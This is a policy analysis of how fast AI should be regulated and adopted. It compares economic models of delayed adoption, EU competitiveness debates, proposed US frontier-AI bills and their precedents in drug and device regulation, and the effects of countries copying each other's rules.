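Private firms would adopt too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the possible harms. A single tax for all sectors could slow adoption but not change which sectors go first. They therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets less dangerous sectors adopt and makes the others wait until the risk is low enough. They see the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems as a similar approach.

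### What regulators learn by waiting

The model assumes that AI improves at the same rate no matter how few people use it, so a sector that waits can later adopt the best version at once, which amounts to instant copying in the earlier equation. The model also covers a single economy, with no foreign rivals to take its markets or attract its developers. These assumptions fit a country that buys its AI from abroad better than one that hopes to build its own.

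A single country also can't get all the protection in the model by waiting. If Denmark keeps AI out of its schools, it avoids the harm to its pupils, but someone abroad can still use AI to launch a cyberattack against the country.

The adoption times are also sensitive to the values assumed in the model. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true values are very uncertain, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their model only works if the new technology's growth rate stays below the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example, so it can't show how long to wait for a technology whose value grows by 50 per cent a year.

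Economists have paid most attention to the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. Some risks become visible only in use, as may have happened with Vioxx. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. In its model, waiting delays the benefits, while society learns more by expanding use but may be unable to reverse it.

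They conclude that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in, and the company may always go more slowly. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In an extension of the model, waiting also helps by giving people time to develop safeguards.

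Other economists have proposed limited trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax on expected harm is not enough because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose that the regulator instead choose between immediate release and a trial, and use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, propose combining a fixed tax on risky research with a firm limit on experiments.

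All these proposals depend on regulators changing the rules as they learn. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises research by Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, who think the EU is badly placed to do this. They argue that the EU has found it harder to adjust its broad rules in response to evidence than to repeal parts of them, while American states can try different rules and copy what works. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026 because the technical standards were late, not because of new evidence about harm. Such a delay gives companies more time but doesn't necessarily produce evidence about whether the systems are safe.

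### Europe's missing technology companies

Many critics of European regulation care more about the companies that build AI than about late access to it. In an influential 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, attributed most of the EU's productivity gap with the United States to the technology sector, according to Encompass's summary. No EU company worth more than €100 billion had been built from scratch in the previous 50 years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion were founded in that period. He named regulation as a significant obstacle.

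The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, took a similar view in a 2026 report. According to a Taiwanese news article, *歐盟監管枷鎖拖累AI發展 企業採用率未達標且三成新創外移* (何, 2026), the report found that about 30 per cent of the most promising European start-ups and growing firms had moved abroad, mainly because of burdensome rules. It also found that 25 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2026, half of the EU's target.

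Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, and a European start-up may have to deal with different national rules before it has many customers. Regulation may also be partly responsible for a shortage of capital, because investors put less money into companies whose future profits they expect it to reduce.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly for reasons other than digital regulation. Europe's capital markets are divided and offer growing companies too little money. Its bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, which discourages risk-taking. Companies can't expand across the continent as easily as American ones can across the United States, and Europe attracts less foreign talent. Europe was also already behind before the AI Act.

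The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, based on a visit by American state lawmakers in December 2025, also lists capital, energy costs, talent, computing power and data as more immediate barriers. It adds that the Act can hardly explain Europe's lag because many of its provisions have not yet taken effect.

The dates support Bradford on the AI Act. Most of Draghi's 50 years had passed even before the GDPR took effect. Close to 30 per cent of European start-ups worth over $1 billion had already moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, according to Draghi's report. The Center for Data Innovation's relocation figure shows no rise since the Act, whether it repeats Draghi's figure or covers later moves.

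A headquarters can also move without the rest of the company. A start-up may register in the United States to attract American investors but keep its engineers in Berlin. Such moves would fit Bradford's explanation at least as well as Draghi's, and the loss of producers would be smaller than the 30 per cent figure.

Europe's gap is older than the new rules, but the rules could still prevent it from catching up. Some of the causes Bradford identifies are also regulatory, since governments write bankruptcy law and maintain the differences between national markets, so the disagreement is partly about which laws to change.

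Britain's experience could support either explanation, regulation or capital. According to 何, Britain's AI industry is worth more than those of France and Germany combined, which the article links to more flexible regulation. But Britain has kept a data protection law much like the GDPR, and it has Europe's largest financial centre. A better test would compare how often different kinds of start-ups leave the EU. Companies that make recruitment or medical AI should leave more often than those that make games or coding tools if regulation is the main cause, and at similar rates if capital is.

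The evidence on use is less worrying for Europe. Encompass reports that a larger share of working-age adults use generative AI in the EU than in the United States, and that the median member state ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, compared with 51st for the United States. A missed target for firms does not show that regulation held them back, because the EU could have set the target too high.

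Encompass also calculates that 13 American technology giants account for only about a fifth of the productivity gap. This is hard to reconcile with Draghi's emphasis on the technology sector, though the sector includes many more than 13 companies. If the calculation is right, most of the gap comes from the rest of the economy, where how companies use technology matters more than where it comes from.

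Still, the two economies have diverged over the past 30 years in how much value their information technology industries create, and European producers have not caught up under any of the rules in force in that time. A further delay for European AI developers would therefore be more likely to last than a delay for users.

### The American bills and their closest precedents

The leading AI companies are American, so a strict US law would affect them more directly than a European one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

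| Proposal | Main requirements | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with tests by independent organisations | Medicines |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests before internal use or release, safety standards, liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Medicines for the tests, none for the growth limits |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Rules that make companies disclose risks |

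Experience with medicines suggests that the regulator's staffing will matter a great deal, since the FDA became much faster once companies paid fees for its reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that a proposed check before release would be effective only if the government's AI testing centre could keep up with every new frontier model. It suggests government testing might be faster than creating a private testing industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

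Even a small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose companies submit four models a month and the regulator can review three. After two years, 24 models are waiting, and the next one submitted will wait eight months. A law that covered only the most advanced models would produce fewer applications, but a model that waits eight months may be out of date before anyone can buy it.

Companies might also release models abroad first, as American drug makers increasingly did after 1962. The SAFE AI Act would make this harder because it requires tests before a company uses a model internally. This requirement would also affect the process METR studied, in which a company's own models speed up its research. A rule that covers only release lets this process continue, although lower sales could leave less money for computing power.

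Unlike a review, the limits on growth would cause a shortfall that widens each year. In the earlier example, a review that makes every model a year late causes a constant shortfall of 33 per cent. A limit that cuts growth in the value of AI from 50 to 25 per cent a year would cause a shortfall of 17 per cent after one year and 42 per cent after three, and the shortfall would keep widening until the government lifted the limit. None of the studies of older technologies covers such a rule. The rule most resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, which works well in their model because the regulator keeps adjusting it.

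Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. In that time, the value of the best AI would nearly double if it grew 50 per cent a year and more than triple if it grew 125 per cent. The Commerce Secretary could, however, order emergency halts almost immediately. Companies might hurry to release models before the tests begin, though some could hold back because of the liability rules.

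The FRONTIER Act is less like drug approval. The original version from July would require audits, incident reports and risk plans, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lighter duties for smaller companies should limit the damage to new entrants. The evidence on disclosure rules, from the study of chlorine plants, is too weak to predict much more.

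*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original bill aimed to prevent a patchwork of state laws and that a Senate draft would also have overridden them. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers could face a federal review as well as separate state requirements. European start-ups complain about similar differences between countries.

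The EU's high-risk rules are closer to the regulation of medical devices. A company must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it, but can often do the check itself. As with devices, the burden will probably be heaviest for inexperienced companies and for the first to bring out a new kind of product.

### If other countries adopt the same rules

European rules often spread abroad because other governments copy them or companies apply them everywhere. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that, of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States.

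Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal framework for managing AI, and 53 per cent of those mentioned the Act, so the 47 per cent amounts to fewer than 100 companies, or about 3 per cent of the sample. Many of them may also have to comply with the Act, because it covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU.

Governments seem to agree most that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus. This requirement would delay releases less than an approval system, since a company can publish its framework while it prepares a model.

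If many countries adopted strict approval rules, the gap between them would shrink, and developers would have less to gain by moving. Users everywhere would still wait longer, but comparisons between countries would again not show that delay.

How long users wait would depend on whether regulators accepted each other's decisions. Suppose five countries each take three months to review a model, and the developer applies to them one after another. The last country gets the model after 15 months. Assuming growth of 50 per cent a year, its users are then 40 per cent behind where they would have been without reviews. If all five countries accept the first review, everyone waits three months and the shortfall is 10 per cent. Small countries, which developers tend to leave until last, would gain most from such an agreement.

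Copying would also limit what countries can learn from one another. A country that waits alone can watch what happens where people already use a model, and so learn some of what it would from using the model itself, without the local risk. If every country waits, that evidence will have to come from tests and limited trials.
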